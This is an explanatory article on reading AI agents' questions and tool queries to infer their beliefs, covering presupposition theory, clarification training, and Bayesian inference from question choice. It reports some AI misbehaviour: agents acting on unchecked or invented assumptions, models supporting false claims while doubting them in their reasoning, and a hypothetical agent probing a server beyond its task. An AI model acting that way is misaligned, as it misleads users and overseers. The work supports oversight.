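Agents also accept what users tell them. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search displayed one reservation but gave a count of two matches. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 18 agents that reliably acted when there was only one match went ahead in an average of 65% of runs. The rate rose to 78% when the user added a claim such as "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva". Agents opened the second record in only a fifth to a quarter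 of runs, although one more search would have displayed it.

A false claim about a record the agents could see had the opposite effect. When the user asked for a folder to be deleted and said it was empty, although its record showed one item, agents acted in 28% of runs, compared with 67% without the claim. The claim apparently gave them something to check. So agents don't accept everything users say, but they seem less careful about records they can't see.

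The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, did much better on the reservation task. When the search reported a second record, they always opened it and then never went ahead. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they went ahead in at least 93% of runs. They had no reason for doubt, so their lack of questions in this case reflects what the tool displayed more than how careful they are.

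Silence and success are therefore both poor evidence that an agent has the facts right. In EgoUseBench, four models completed 78 tasks in which the user's request might fit several items. In 69 of these runs, the agent picked an item while the request still fitted at least two that would have required different choices. Only three of the successful agents had received an answer that settled which item the user meant. Most of the others guessed correctly, and they would look well informed in a log that contained only questions and results.

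An engineer can treat tool arguments, the values an agent enters in a lookup or command, as presuppositions. *Agent-Diff* (2026) defines an invented argument as an identifier, name, time or web address that the agent presents as true although nothing in its record or the user's input supports it. To find these, the engineer can trace each value back to where it first appeared. If it came from the user or an earlier result, the agent had some reason to use it. Otherwise the agent assumed it, unless it could have worked the value out, as it could with next Tuesday's date. It is unlikely to have worked out an eight-digit customer number.

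### How training changes questions

Developers have responded to models' failure to ask questions by training them to ask. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a set of 800 test dialogues. In half of them, the researchers removed details that the answer depends on. In the other half, they added false claims that the model should correct. Each dialogue has a rubric listing the missing details or false claims. In one example, the researchers removed the patient's age, medical history and heart-trace findings from a question about chest pain.

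They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards based on such lists. Before the last turn of a dialogue, the model scores as follows:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about part of the list | 0.8 |
| Asks about the whole list at once | 1.0 |

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and asking yet another question costs 2.

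After training on missing details, the model obtained everything on the list before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. On another test, it asked questions on 94.1% of vague tasks, up from 64.7%, compared with 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.7% for GPT-4.1. But it also asked questions on 37.5% of clear tasks, up from none. These percentages are rough because they appear to come from 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones. A version trained on false claims asked unnecessary questions more often. In 46.3% of the dialogues with false claims, it asked at least one more question after everything had been settled.

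An engineer who didn't know about this training could easily mistake a question about something already settled for confusion when it is only a trained habit. The reward also favours asking about everything at once, so a long question about age, history, symptoms and test results needn't reflect any reasoning about why each one matters.

Other researchers reward a question for how much its answer helps, measured as information gain. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give an example from a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A user asked for the operating loss carryforward, a tax item, without naming a year. The untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked, "Which period are you asking about?" and answered correctly.

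The trained model's question shows that it treats the period as open. "Could you provide more context?" would fit almost any request, so it is weak evidence of what the model believes. It is better evidence of how the model was trained, since training often leaves models with a few polite, all-purpose questions. It may not even show that the model is unsure. When the researchers prompted the untrained model to decide whether to ask, it asked on 41.0% of clear requests and 32.9% of ambiguous ones.

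In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) made the simulated user in training reveal details only in reply to a specific and relevant question, because a more helpful user would have let the model earn its reward with generic ones. Their model went from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3, and the agent it assisted succeeded slightly more often. In this system, a separate small model writes the questions and the agent does the work. A false assumption in a question might therefore belong only to the small model, not to the agent, which is a good reason to record which model wrote each question.

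Training of this kind probably makes questions more informative about beliefs, because a specific question assumes more than a vague one. But asking specific questions can also become a habit. After training, the model in the financial example still asked for clarification on 26.0% of clear requests. An engineer can test for this by giving an agent similar tasks with nothing missing. If the agent asks about the period even when the user has named one, it is asking out of habit.

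### People and models in a building task

The evidence from students would carry over better if models asked questions for the same reasons as people. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares models with people using 100 dialogues from Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see a target structure and tells another, the builder, how to make it from coloured blocks. The researchers gave language models the dialogue up to a certain point and had them reply as the builder.

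The human builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. In 16 places, an expression such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing in the game, and they never asked which. Llama 3.3, the model that asked most, asked five times. The human builders asked about the task, such as which way the blocks should face, or tried to guess the plan by asking "Are we repeating the structure?" They also often placed some blocks and then asked "like that?", which none of the models did.

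"Like that?" is a common-ground question, but its wording doesn't show what the builder believes. The blocks the builder has already placed do, so a log that kept the question but left out the preceding action would be useless here. "Are we repeating the structure?" is much more informative because it shows what the builder thinks the architect has in mind.

The comparison has a serious weakness. The researchers' prompt told the models that they *must* include a question if an instruction might be unclear, and the reply form had a space for one. The paper mentions no similar instruction to the human builders. The models were also small or old by today's standards, and a single person judged which questions were relevant. Still, people seem to let an ambiguity pass when a wrong guess is easy to fix, and an agent that does the same with a company's database takes a much bigger risk.

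### Sorting six queries

An agent that arranges deliveries for a furniture shop might make the six invented queries below. The reasons in the table are first guesses that the surrounding record could prove wrong.

| Query | Likely reason | What the agent seems to believe | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the user: "Is the March invoice in euros or dollars?" | Knowledge deficit | There is a March invoice, in one of these currencies | The shop's invoices |
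| To another agent: "Saturday's delivery still goes to Mrs Khan, right?" | Common ground | There is a delivery on Saturday, and it goes to Mrs Khan | The delivery list, and where the agent got the name |
| To the user: "Can I cancel the old order now?" | Social coordination | There is an old order, and the user may cancel it | Whether the order exists and who placed it |
| Web search: "Leeds warehouse loading dock height" | Knowledge deficit | Perhaps that the shop's goods go through a warehouse in Leeds | Earlier mentions of Leeds in the record |
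| Tool lookup: supplier number 2041 | Knowledge deficit | The supplier it wants has this number | Where the number first appeared |
| To the user: "Could you tell me a little more about what you need?" | Unclear; perhaps only habit | Almost nothing | Whether the agent asks this on clear tasks too |

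## Finding what a question takes for granted and checking it

An agent that asks "Does Saturday's delivery still go to Mrs Khan?" assumes that Mrs Khan was due to receive it. Only the word "still" conveys that assumption, and a quick reader will probably miss it. Philosophers and linguists have developed ways to find such assumptions, and several groups have recently measured how well AI models handle them.

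### The king of France

The modern idea of presupposition grew out of a dispute about the sentence "The king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell thought the sentence was false because it claims in part that France has a king. In 1950 P. F. Strawson argued that it is neither true nor false. As Cohen (2008) explains in *Strawson*, a speaker has to pick someone out before saying anything about him. If there is nobody to pick out, the speaker has said nothing about anyone. On this view, one sentence presupposes another if the first can be true or false only when the second is true.

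The dispute matters in practice for agents. Suppose a company has one staging database and an agent asks, "Does the second staging database have a backup?" A lookup tool might search for a backup, find none and return "no", which is also the answer under Russell's analysis. The agent could then try to back up a database that doesn't exist. So a "no" in the log doesn't show that anyone corrected the agent, and only a reply such as "there is no second staging database" would show it.

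Strawson's definition of presupposition is about sentences, while Stalnaker's is about the people who use them. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* suggests that the two views are closer than they look, because Strawson was discussing particular uses of a sentence, which is close to discussing the speaker. An engineer can use Strawson's definition to find an assumption in an agent's question, then use Stalnaker's to ask whether the agent actually holds it.

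### Words that carry assumptions

Linguists call an expression that introduces a presupposition a trigger. Most of the triggers below are on the list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the queries are invented.

| Trigger | Agent query | What the agent takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | "Where is the backup server?" | There is a backup server |
| "which of the two" | "Which of the two invoices is overdue?" | There are exactly two invoices, and one is overdue |
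| "again" | "Should I send the reminder again?" | Someone has already sent it |
| "stop" | "Has the nightly job stopped running?" | The job used to run |
| "why did" | "Why did the payment fail?" | The payment failed |
| "know" | "Does the client know that the price went up?" | The price went up |
| "before" | "Did we save the logs before the server moved?" | The server moved |
| "it was … who" | "Was it Priya who approved the refund?" | Someone approved the refund |

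As with the stolen tarts, a presupposition survives when a statement becomes a question. It also survives negation, which linguists use as their standard test. Someone who hears "The nightly job has stopped running" learns that the job used to run and that it isn't running now. Someone who hears "The nightly job hasn't stopped running" or "Maybe the nightly job has stopped running" still learns that it used to run, but not that it has stopped. The claim that the job used to run is therefore a presupposition, while the claim that it isn't running now is an ordinary assertion.

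Enguehard notes in *Explaining presupposition projection in (coordinations of) polar questions* that a yes-no question presupposes everything the matching statement does. An engineer can therefore turn the question into a statement and run the test on that. A "why" or "which" question has no single matching statement, but she can write down a few possible answers and see what they share. For example, if the agent asks why a payment failed, possible answers are "It failed because the card had expired" and "It failed because the bank was offline", and both presuppose that the payment failed.

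It's best to try several versions of a sentence, because a single version can mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't.

Triggers also have exceptions. An American general once told reporters, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", and clearly wasn't assuming that he was. Similarly, an agent that asks "Do we know that the backup finished?" is probably asking whether it finished. An earlier part of the question can also cancel an assumption. Enguehard's example, about an imaginary country, is "Is Syldavia a monarchy, and is the Syldavian monarch a progressive?" Someone who asked only the second half would be assuming that Syldavia has a monarch, but someone who asks the whole question isn't. A program that searched an agent's log for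 "the second staging database" would therefore raise a false alarm over "Is there a second staging database, and is the second staging database backed up?"

Questions with "or" are harder to interpret in writing than in speech. When people ask "Is John here or is Mary here?" with a falling tone at the end, they assume that exactly one of the two is present. With a rising tone, they allow for the answer "neither". An agent's typed question has no tone, so unless the context helps, a reader can't tell whether the agent has ruled out "neither".

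### Yes-no questions that lean one way

"Is there a second database?" and "Isn't there a second database?" have the same two possible answers, and neither presupposes that the database exists. But most people would assume that someone asking the second question thought it did. *Simplifying the Evidential Condition on asking polar questions* (Goodhue, 2023) sets out when each wording sounds natural. The table applies these conditions to the database.

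| Question | What the asker already believed | What the situation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a second database?" | No condition | That there is one, or nothing either way |
| "Is there not a second database?" | No condition | That there isn't one |
| "Isn't there a second database?" | That there is one | No condition |

In one of the examples behind these conditions, someone who has spent all day in a windowless office sees a colleague come in with a wet umbrella. "Is it raining?" is natural there, while "Is it not raining?" and "Isn't it raining?" are odd. In another, a person who thought Mo's house was blue hears a friend call it the red one down the street. "Isn't Mo's house blue?" and "Is Mo's house not blue?" are then natural, and "Is Mo's house blue?" is odd.

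Earlier linguists thought that "Isn't it…?" was also wrong whenever the situation already pointed to yes. Goodhue disagrees and gives a counterexample. A woman in a windowless lab tells a colleague that she thinks she heard it's raining. A third person walks in with a slightly wet shirt, and she asks, "Isn't it raining?" The question sounds fine, even though the wet shirt is evidence of rain. So when an agent asks, "Isn't there a second database?", the question shows that the agent already believed there was one, but not whether it has since found evidence for or against that belief.

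Adding "or not" to a question may indicate that the asker has seen conflicting evidence. "Are you coming to the party or not?" is a strange way to open a conversation, but it is natural after a friend has given several reasons for and against coming. If an agent asks "Is there a second database or not?", the engineer can check the log for conflicting evidence.

A language model may not follow these conditions. It may write "Shouldn't we back this up first?" because that sounds more polite than an instruction. Some people also use "is there not" as a formal version of "isn't there". A leaning is therefore weaker evidence than a presupposition, so it's better to record the two separately. If an earlier note in the log mentions two databases, the leaning probably reflects a real belief.

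### Checking the staging-database question

The usual way to check a question is to list its presuppositions and fact-check each one. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, trace this approach to work from 2021 and include prompts for doing it with a language model. In some versions, the model first rewrites the question as a statement. For an agent's log, it would help to add a step that drops trivial assumptions and a third label, "unverifiable", beside "true" and "false".

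Dropping trivial assumptions matters because there are so many. The encyclopedia's article on presupposition starts by listing what its own first sentences take for granted, including that the readers know English, that there are at least two of them and that the article has more than one author. In *What Makes a Good Query*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed 369,837 queries to find which features accompany made-up answers from GPT-4o. Presuppositions were common even in the safest queries. Having one raised the odds of a riskier rating by about 6%, whereas a lack of specific detail more than doubled them. Flagging every query that contains a presupposition would therefore be useless.

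An assumption is worth keeping if the agent could plausibly have got it wrong and the mistake would affect its work. In "Which of the two staging databases should I migrate first?", this rules out the assumptions that the company has databases and that the user can read. Suppose the user's request was "Migrate staging to the new server". The rest of the list might look like this:

| What the agent takes for granted | Where it shows | Record to check | Label |
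|---|---|---|---|
| There are exactly two staging databases | "the two" | Hosting provider's list of databases | False: there is one |
| The user wants every staging database migrated | "first" | The user's request | True |
| Neither database has moved yet | "first" | Migration log | True for the one that exists |
| One of them should go before the other | "which … first" | The team's migration plan | Unverifiable: the plan gives no order |
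| The user can decide the order | The choice of whom to ask | List of who manages which system | Unverifiable: the list doesn't cover migrations |

The last assumption comes from the agent's choice of whom to ask, so a program that searched only for trigger words would miss it. The assumption about the number of databases should be checked first, because if there is only one, there is no order to ask about.

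The label can depend on which record is used for the check. The hosting provider's list should include every database the company runs there, so a database missing from it almost certainly doesn't exist, unless the company also runs some elsewhere. A page of notes on the company's internal website may be out of date, so a database missing from it should count as unverifiable. The record also has to show the facts as they stood when the agent asked, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Otherwise, the agent could have written "two staging databases" into a configuration file, and checking that file would appear to confirm the agent's mistake.

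The user's reply isn't a safe substitute for a record, because people often accept a presupposition they hadn't heard before, which linguists call accommodation. In *Common Ground* (2002), Stalnaker discusses the sentence "I have to pick up my sister at the airport". A listener who didn't know that the speaker had a sister simply accepts that she has one. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that this depends on plausibility, so a listener is more likely to let "I have to take my dog to the vet" pass than "I have to take my penguin to the vet". A second staging database is plausible, so a busy user who doesn't know how many there are may well answer "do the older one first", which gives the agent apparent confirmation that there are two.

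### Whether the agent believes it

After finding a false presupposition, the engineer still has to check whether the agent believes it or is treating it as true for another reason, such as following its instructions. She looks in the log for the earliest mention of a second database. If it came from the user, she learns little from the question about how the agent reads the company's systems, though she may still need to step in before the agent acts on the user's mistake. If nothing before the question mentions two databases, the agent probably introduced the error itself.

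An agent may also use a description it knows is false because it is convenient. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a party that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher. She knows the man is drinking mineral water from a cocktail glass, but she thinks Bob takes it for a martini, so the description will help him find the right person. An agent might likewise write "the new server" because its user does, although it has read that the server is six years old. If the agent's private notes give the correct age, or its commands suit an old machine, the false description probably comes from the user's wording rather than the agent's beliefs.

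The agent may also be testing the assumption. Stalnaker imagines being in a country whose language he doesn't speak and asking a stranger in English whether there is a public toilet nearby. He has no reason to think the stranger understands English, but it's worth a try. An agent that looks up "staging-2" may likewise be trying to find out whether anything has that name. You can usually tell from what it does after a failed lookup. An agent that was testing will drop the name or note that no such database exists. One that believed the database existed is more likely to try another spelling or report that the database is offline. A plan written before the lookup that includes "check whether there is a second database" also suggests a test.

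These checks use only the log, so they can give evidence for or against a false belief but can't prove that the agent holds it. They also take time, so an engineer with hundreds of queries to read will want a model to do at least the first pass.

### When models answer the question

A model may have to answer a question that contains a false presupposition, or it may have to judge whether the presupposition is true. When it answers, it should also challenge the presupposition. An agent that receives a question from another agent has the first task.

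*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this first situation with about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. The researchers put each claim into five queries. The first asked about the claim neutrally, the next two expressed increasing belief in it, and the last two asked for or demanded an article supporting it. The researchers ran six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. Another model labeled whether each answer agreed with the claim, and its labels closely matched human annotators' labels on a sample of about 400.

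The models left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged with reasoning on, and 28% to 55% with it off or at its lowest setting. At the strongest wording, even the reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70%. The averages may understate the problem a little, because they include the neutral queries, which contain no false assumption. The figures for the strongest wording probably overstate the problem for agents' questions, because few agents demand an article in support of their own mistakes. The models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

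Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning but still supported the claim. In 43%, it left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the facts. So when one agent answers another's question, the answering agent's reasoning may include doubts that its reply omits.

Sieker and colleagues tested whether the trigger affects how often a model accepts a false assumption. They wrote 1,104 prompts in German about events that never happened, such as a party leader holding a language course at a rival party's conference, using 23 triggers of seven types. GPT-4o rejected 84% of the false assumptions, Llama-3-8B accepted half of them, and Mistral-7B rejected 2%. GPT-4o accepted false assumptions most often after verbs like "resent" and "regret", and Llama did so most often with particles.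 These are old models, and the researchers chose events that people would reject at once, so the test didn't cover plausible false assumptions.

A model that fails to challenge a false assumption may lack the facts, or it may have them and still go along with the asker. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested which explanation applies, using 38 political claims on which German parties had stated their positions. For a given party and claim, they asked models directly whether the party was in favour, and then whether it was not in favour. They also wrote 882 loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that a party held a view it rejects. A model that answers both direct questions correctly but accepts the loaded one had the information and didn't use it.

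### When models judge the assumption

A model that reviews an agent's log doesn't have to answer the agent's questions, so it has less reason to be agreeable. Wang and colleagues found that models in this position reject too much instead.

They gave models lists of presuppositions already known to be true or false, so mistakes in the listing step couldn't affect the result. One set came from *Cancer-Myth*, which includes some patient questions without false assumptions. Another came from Syn-QA2, which pairs artificial questions that contain a false assumption, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?", with ones that don't. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash across eight set-ups, with and without reasoning, supporting documents and web search.

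| Test set | False presuppositions it rejected | True presuppositions it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *Cancer-Myth* | 93–98% | 13–33% |
| Syn-QA2 | 92–97% | 51–76% |

A program that always printed "false" would score 100% in the first column, so the high scores there can be misleading. Some of the smaller models came close to always answering "false". Qwen2.5-7B, when given every available document, rejected all the false presuppositions about cancer but accepted only 7% of the true ones. The models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. The prompt may have made this worse by asking for a single word, "true" or "false". A third label for uncertainty might help, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

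Most questions are sound, so these errors add up. Of 100 questions that the researchers sampled from real conversations with chatbots, about 13 contained a false presupposition. Suppose a model checks 1,000 assumptions at that rate, with the accuracy of Gemini's best set-up on Syn-QA2. It would correctly flag about 122 of the 130 false assumptions and wrongly flag about 206 of the 870 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be mistaken. (The share of false assumptions in agents' queries could be higher or lower than 13%.)

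Wang and colleagues also measured what this does to answers. They scored replies from 1 to 5, where a good reply to a flawed question corrects it and a good reply to a sound question just answers it. Methods that improved replies to flawed questions almost always made replies to sound ones worse. With *F* as the average score on flawed questions and *T* as the average on sound ones, the expected score in ordinary use is

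0.13 × *F* + 0.87 × *T*.

By this measure, answering the question without looking for false presuppositions scored best, and having the model first decide whether the question contained one scored worst. Sound questions have a weight of 0.87 and flawed ones 0.13, so each point a method loses on sound questions cancels a gain of 6.7 points on flawed ones, more than the four points a five-point scale allows. Similarly, an agent whose reviewer kept disputing its correct assumptions would waste time rechecking facts or abandon good plans.

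Reasoning lowered the share of true presuppositions in Syn-QA2 that Gemini accepted, from 68% to 53% when it had four supporting passages. Giving it every available passage instead of none also lowered the share, from 74% to 66%, while web search raised it slightly, to 76%. A reviewing model may therefore do better with the one record needed to check a presupposition than with a company's entire documentation. Counting the databases on a list should also be easier than judging a claim about cancer, though none of these studies tested models on an agent's local facts.

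To check the assumption in the staging query, an engineer can give a model the hosting provider's list and ask two separate questions, modeled on the direct questions that Lachenmaier and colleagues used: "Is it true that there are two staging databases?" and "Is it true that there are not two staging databases?" This replaces asking the model to find false assumptions in the query. A model that has read the list should say no to the first and yes to the second. If it says no to both, it is probably rejecting every claim it is given, and the engineer should count the assumption as unverifiable until she has looked at the list herself.

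## Inferring beliefs and goals from which question was chosen

Suppose a company runs one of its services on server B. An agent that has to restart the service asks its user, "Which configuration does server A use?" The question assumes nothing false, because server A exists and has a configuration, so the user can answer it. But an engineer who reads the log may suspect, from the agent's choice of question, that it thinks the service runs on server A.

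The evidence of this mistake is in the agent's choice of question, so checking presuppositions won't catch it. To use that evidence, the engineer has to reason backwards from the question to the agent's beliefs and goals, which is called inverse inference. She lists the combinations of beliefs and goals the agent might have, estimates how likely an agent with each combination would be to ask this question, and gives more weight to the combinations that make the question likely.

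### The calculation

The engineer's reasoning follows Bayes' rule. If *q* is the question, *b* is what the agent believes and *g* is its goal, then

P(*b*, *g* | *q*) ∝ P(*q* | *b*, *g*) × P(*b*, *g*).

The prior P(*b*, *g*) is how probable the engineer considered that belief and goal before she saw the question. The likelihood P(*q* | *b*, *g*) is the probability that an agent with that belief and goal would ask it. The posterior P(*b*, *g* | *q*) is how probable she should consider them now. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". She multiplies prior by likelihood for each combination of belief and goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

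The likelihood is the hard part, because it requires a model of how the agent chooses its questions. A common approach assumes that the agent prefers questions that teach it a lot and cost it little:

P(*q* | *b*, *g*) = exp(β[EIG(*q*) − *c*(*q*)]) / Σ exp(β[EIG(*q*′) − *c*(*q*′)]).

The sum covers every question *q*′ that the agent could have asked, including *q* itself. EIG(*q*) is the expected information gain, and *c*(*q*) is the penalty for asking, such as a delay or an annoyed user, in the same units. The number β sets how strongly the agent prefers better questions. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and when β is very high, it almost always asks the best question. A rule of this form is called a softmax.

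The expected information gain is

EIG(*q*) = Σ P(*a* | *q*, *b*) × [*H*(*b*) − *H*(*b* | *a*)].

Here the sum covers the possible answers *a*, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. *H*(*b*) is the agent's uncertainty before asking, and *H*(*b* | *a*) is its uncertainty after answer *a*. Both are entropies, *H* = −Σ P(*h*) log₂ P(*h*), where *h* runs through the possibilities the agent wants to decide between. The agent's goal determines which possibilities these are. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when it sees two equally likely possibilities.

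In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) use this measure of gain to judge people's questions. In *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) combine it with a softmax to infer beliefs from questions.

In the server example, say the agent wants to know which server runs the service and whether that server has the old configuration or the new one. What it can expect to learn by asking about server A depends on what it already believes:

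- If it thinks the service runs on A, only the configuration is open. The answer settles it, for a gain of 1 bit.
- If it is unsure, there are four equally likely combinations of server and configuration, or 2 bits of uncertainty. Hearing that A has the old configuration rules out only one of them and leaves 1.5 bits, for a gain of half a bit. It would do better to ask which server runs the service, which gains a full bit.
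- If it knows the service runs on B, it gains nothing.

Suppose the agent could ask only about A's configuration, B's configuration or which server runs the service, all with equal effort. With β at 3, an agent that thinks the service is on A asks about A's configuration 91% of the time, compared with 15% for one that is unsure and 5% for one that knows it is on B. A real agent has many more possible questions, so the actual percentages would probably be lower, but only their ratios affect the result.

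### What the server question suggests

The engineer might start from these rounded, invented numbers:

| What the agent believes | Prior | Likelihood of the question | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the service is on A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Is unsure | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Knows it is on B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 25% |

A single question raises the probability of a mistaken belief from 10% to 50%, even though its wording contains no error. That is far from proof, but it justifies checking again before the agent restarts anything.

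The table also omits the possibility that the agent knows the service is on B and is inspecting A for some purpose other than restarting the service. It may want to copy A's settings, which would be harmless, or it may be looking around a server it has no legitimate reason to inspect. Suppose the engineer moves 0.1 of the prior from "knows it is on B" to this new explanation and gives it a likelihood of 0.6, the same as "thinks the service is on A". The probability that the agent is mistaken falls to 34%, equal to that of the new explanation. The agent's behavior hasn't changed, but the original 50% was too high because the engineer hadn't considered this other reason for it.

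The two explanations make the question equally likely, so studying it further won't help her choose between them. Whichever she thought more probable beforehand will still seem more probable afterwards. She needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, so she asks the agent which server it is going to restart, and it says A.

| What the agent believes and wants | Prior | Likelihood of the question | After the question | Likelihood of saying "A" | After the reply |
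|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the service is on A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 34% | 0.95 | 75% |
| Is unsure | 0.3 | 0.1 | 17% | 0.5 | 20% |
| Knows it is on B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.05 | 2% |
| Knows it is on B but is inspecting A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 34% | 0.05 | 4% |

If the agent had said B instead, with the likelihoods reversed, the probability of a mistaken belief would have dropped to 3%, and the probability of "inspecting A" would have risen to 58%. Either reply is useful because an agent with a mistaken belief would answer differently from one inspecting A. Asking which operating system A runs would probably have left the two explanations equally likely.

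The same calculation extends to a series of actions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula for inferring an agent's goal and its changing beliefs together, multiplying in the likelihood of each action. In this formula, the agent chooses actions by the estimated effort of reaching the goal instead of by information gain, so it would also cover an agent that stops asking questions and starts working.

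### How people interpret questions

People seem to make similar inferences without doing any arithmetic. In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020) had 40 adults watch an explorer decide whether to collect a map before searching an island for treasure. They judged how much the explorer already knew about the treasure's location and expected the map to show. Their judgments correlated at 0.86 with the predictions of a model in which explorers weigh what they could learn against the effort required.

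They had to judge both because an explorer who leaves the map behind may know where the treasure is or may think the map is useless. It also matters how hard the information is to get, because people often go without information they lack when it is hard to get and often check what they already know when checking is easy.

An agent can usually look something up with little effort, so it may do so even when it is fairly sure of the answer. Suppose it is 95% sure which of two servers it needs, which leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. If the effort of a lookup is equivalent to 0.05 bits and the interruption of asking the user to 0.5, a lookup that settles the matter is worthwhile but asking is not. An agent that considers the two servers equally likely has a full bit to gain, so either would be worthwhile. A question to the user therefore suggests more doubt than a lookup does, provided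 the agent's training hasn't taught it to ask regardless of the interruption.

People also infer what an asker wants. *Why do you ask?*, by Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, models a classic finding that people answer the same question in more or less detail depending on the goal they attribute to the asker. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, by Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a café that has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, but no iced tea. A plain "no" would answer a customer who asks "Do you have iced tea?", but in stories like this one, people usually offered the closest substitute, such as the iced coffee, and hardly ever the wine. When a second experiment kept the available items the same but changed the situation, people offered different substitutes.

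A later paper with a similar title, *Why do you ask? The informational dynamics of questions and answers*, predicts that people who know others will guess at their goals may choose questions that make those goals clearer. Across three experiments in which the answerer didn't know the asker's goal, models without this kind of social reasoning failed to explain important parts of what people did.

The experiments show that people readily infer goals from questions, and an engineer will do so too, whether or not she writes down her priors. The experiments don't show how often people infer the right goal. The café customer wasn't real, so nobody could check whether the customer wanted something cold or something with caffeine.

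She could ask a language model to suggest explanations she has missed, but it may miss some too. In a small study reported in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), 35 people each named three goals that someone might have in asking a question, and language models did the same. The models' more specific suggestions were less likely than people's to mention social reasons, such as getting something for a friend, and more likely to mention particular preferences, such as dietary restrictions. A model might similarly overlook the possibility that an agent is asking on behalf of another agent.

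### Robots that reveal what they have learned

Robotics allows a more direct test, because researchers can inspect a robot's program to see what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) studies robots that learn a person's preferences by showing two motions and asking which is better. In the main example, a robot arm putting away dishes has learned to stack them but doesn't know how high to carry them.

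The most informative question for the robot might compare a low motion that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't, because the two heights are far apart. But a person who sees that question will probably conclude that the robot is still unsure about stacking. If both motions stack the dishes and only the height varies, the person can see what the robot knows, although the robot may learn less from the answer.

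Habibian and colleagues model the viewer's inference as

P(*Q* | *z*) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − *z*‖²).

Here *z* describes what the robot has learned by giving the average and spread of each feature, such as height, in the motions it would now choose. The symbols μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of the same features in the motions that question *Q* shows. The viewer expects these values to match *z*. If both motions in a question stack the dishes, the spread for stacking is zero, so the viewer infers that the robot is sure about stacking.

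The robot then chooses the question that maximises

*I*(θ; *a* | *Q*) + λ × *b*_H(*z*).

The first term is the information that the person's answer *a* is expected to give the robot about their preferences, θ. In the second term, *b*_H(*z*) is how strongly the person will believe the truth about what the robot has learned. λ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. When λ is zero, the robot asks questions only to learn. When λ is above zero, its questions become mostly a way of showing what it knows as it learns more, because answers give it less new information.

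In an online study, 50 people watched the robot ask questions it had chosen purely to be revealing, which made this the easiest possible test. They correctly identified which of three preferences the robot was sure about, whether it was unsure about one or two.

The researchers then had people teach a real robot arm to compare the combined rule with one that chose questions only for the information they would provide. In the first study, ten participants answered eight questions per task. They found the combined rule's questions easier to answer and more revealing, but noticed no significant difference in how well the robot learned.

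Ten new participants did two tasks in a second study. In one, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions, people who had seen the combined rule's questions noticed that the robot hadn't learned this. Those who had seen purely informative questions were undecided about everything, including what the robot had learned. In the other task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six questions with the combined rule, but never before the limit of 12 with purely informative questions.

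An agent that asks questions only to learn has no reason to make its beliefs easy to see, so a casual reading of its questions may miss them. In Habibian and colleagues' simulations, viewers found out no more about what the robot had learned from questions chosen to inform the robot than from random ones. Even when the robot was trying to be clear, the simulated viewers couldn't tell what it had learned from a single question, but they could when they remembered the last three.

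But questions chosen only to gain information can still reveal what a robot believes. The simulated viewers wrongly expected such questions to resemble what the robot knew. Keurulainen and colleagues simulated a viewer who correctly assumed that the questions were chosen to gain information. In their example, a car website shows a shopper pairs of cars to find out how much the shopper wants to spend. The website is fairly sure that the shopper wants a cheap car, but the shopper wants a more expensive one.

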